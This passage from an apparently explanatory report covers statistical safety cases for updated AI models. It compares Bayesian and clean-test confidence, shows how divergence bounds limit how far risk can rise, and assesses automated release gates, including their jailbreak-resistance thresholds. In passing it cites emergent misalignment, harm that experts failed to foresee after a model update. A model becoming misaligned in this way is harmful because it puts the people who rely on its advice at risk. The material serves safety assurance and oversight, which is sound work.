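The old record still reduces the amount of testing needed. In the last column, the company needs about 83,000 clean answers to become 95 per cent confident that the updated model meets the tolerance, whereas the clean-test rule requires 300,000. The 95 per cent means something different in each case, though. In the clean-test rule, it is how often the method would catch an unacceptable model, and it requires no prior beliefs. The Bayesian 95 per cent is a degree of belief, and is only as reliable as the beliefs used to calculate it.

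It is hard to justify being 95 per cent sure that an update to a language model did no harm. The experts who failed to predict emergent misalignment might well have been that confident. Unlike engineering judgement, a verified limit on the probability ratio can guarantee that the risk has risen by no more than a stated factor, although it cannot show that the updated model is no worse. If that factor is 2.5, the company replaces $p$ with 2.5 in a million and keeps $\theta$ at 95 per cent. After 300,000 clean answers, its confidence is then at least 99.4 per cent, almost the same as if it had been certain that the update did no harm.

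The calculation also shows that the company cannot treat three million clean answers from the reference and 300,000 from the updated model as 3.3 million clean answers from one system. The reference's answers put an upper limit on the reference's risk, but the limit they imply for the updated model is a multiple of that.

### Updates in published AI safety-case frameworks

None of the examples in this section is a published safety case that rests on a divergence bound, though a developer may have written one. General frameworks for AI safety cases discuss comparisons with existing systems and evidence that must still hold after an update, and such a bound could be used for either.

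Lee and colleagues' framework, which draws on a review of 112 earlier studies, includes reusable patterns for systems that keep changing and for judging risk relative to an existing system. They want each new version's claims and evidence to be traceable and updated as the system changes. They are wary of arguments that a system is "no worse than baseline", because the baseline is often a human or automated service that nobody certified, and because the comparison replaces deduction with statistical inference.

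Suppose a telephone advice line gives harmful advice once in 50,000 calls, and the safety case for an assistant sets a limit of one harmful answer in 100,000. An assistant exactly as safe as the telephone line would give harmful answers at twice that limit. This might still be acceptable, because patients may have no better alternative, but the comparison with the telephone line can't show that the assistant meets the limit. The health company's argument avoids this problem by measuring its baseline and setting the tolerance separately. A verified ratio limit also makes the step from the reference to the updated model deductive again, although the limit on the reference's risk still comes from sampling.

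No committee can review a new safety case every night. Zhao's 2026 AAAI paper, *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes replacing human approval with an automatic gate that either releases a version or blocks it. The gate reads machine-readable safety assertions. Each assertion records a property, how it was measured, the result, the evidence, the conditions under which the assertion holds, and a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the exact model or dataset it describes. In one example, an image classifier has a robustness score of 0.85 against a particular attack on a particular set of photographs.

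When a component changes, a propagation rule determines what happens to its assertions. Zhao gives the example of a dataset certified as free of personal information. A model trained on it may memorise data, so the yes-or-no assertion about the dataset becomes a score for how well the model withstands attacks that try to reveal its training data. Other rules combine assertions. If two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, a cautious rule gives the pair a score of 0.6. In a prototype built around a system that retrieves documents before answering, the gate blocked versions that did not meet the safety policy.

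The health company could write its argument in this form. One assertion would be that the reference's risk is at most 3.3 in a million, supported by the 1.4 million clean test answers and the judge's catch rate. Another would be that the rejection rule, with its fallback to the reference, allows the risk to rise at most threefold. The propagation rule would multiply the two numbers, and the gate would compare the result with the tolerance. Because the first assertion includes the reference model's hash, replacing the reference with a newer checkpoint would invalidate that assertion.

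The company would have to choose the rules carefully, because the gate would apply a wrong rule as reliably as a correct one. If one assertion limited each night's KL divergence to 0.1 nats, a rule that added up the nightly limits would be mathematically wrong. Taking the worse of two scores would also be wrong for the probability of harm. If the assistant used two components that each caused harm once in 150,000 answers, the combined risk could be as high as one in 75,000, which is above the tolerance of one in 100,000 even though each component meets it.

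Thresholds need the same care. One of Zhao's example policies requires a score above 0.95 for resistance to jailbreaks. If that score were the share of attacks that fail, the policy would accept a model even if almost one attack in 20 succeeded. That may be a reasonable condition for releasing a prototype, but it is far from the levels of risk in the assistant's safety case.

An automatic gate can check every night that the ratio limit is in force, the hashes match and the test results are recent enough. It cannot check whether the judge misses a whole category of harm, or whether doctors would still agree with the definition of a harmful answer, so people need to review those premises on a slower schedule. The assertions that depend on them should expire if the review does not take place.
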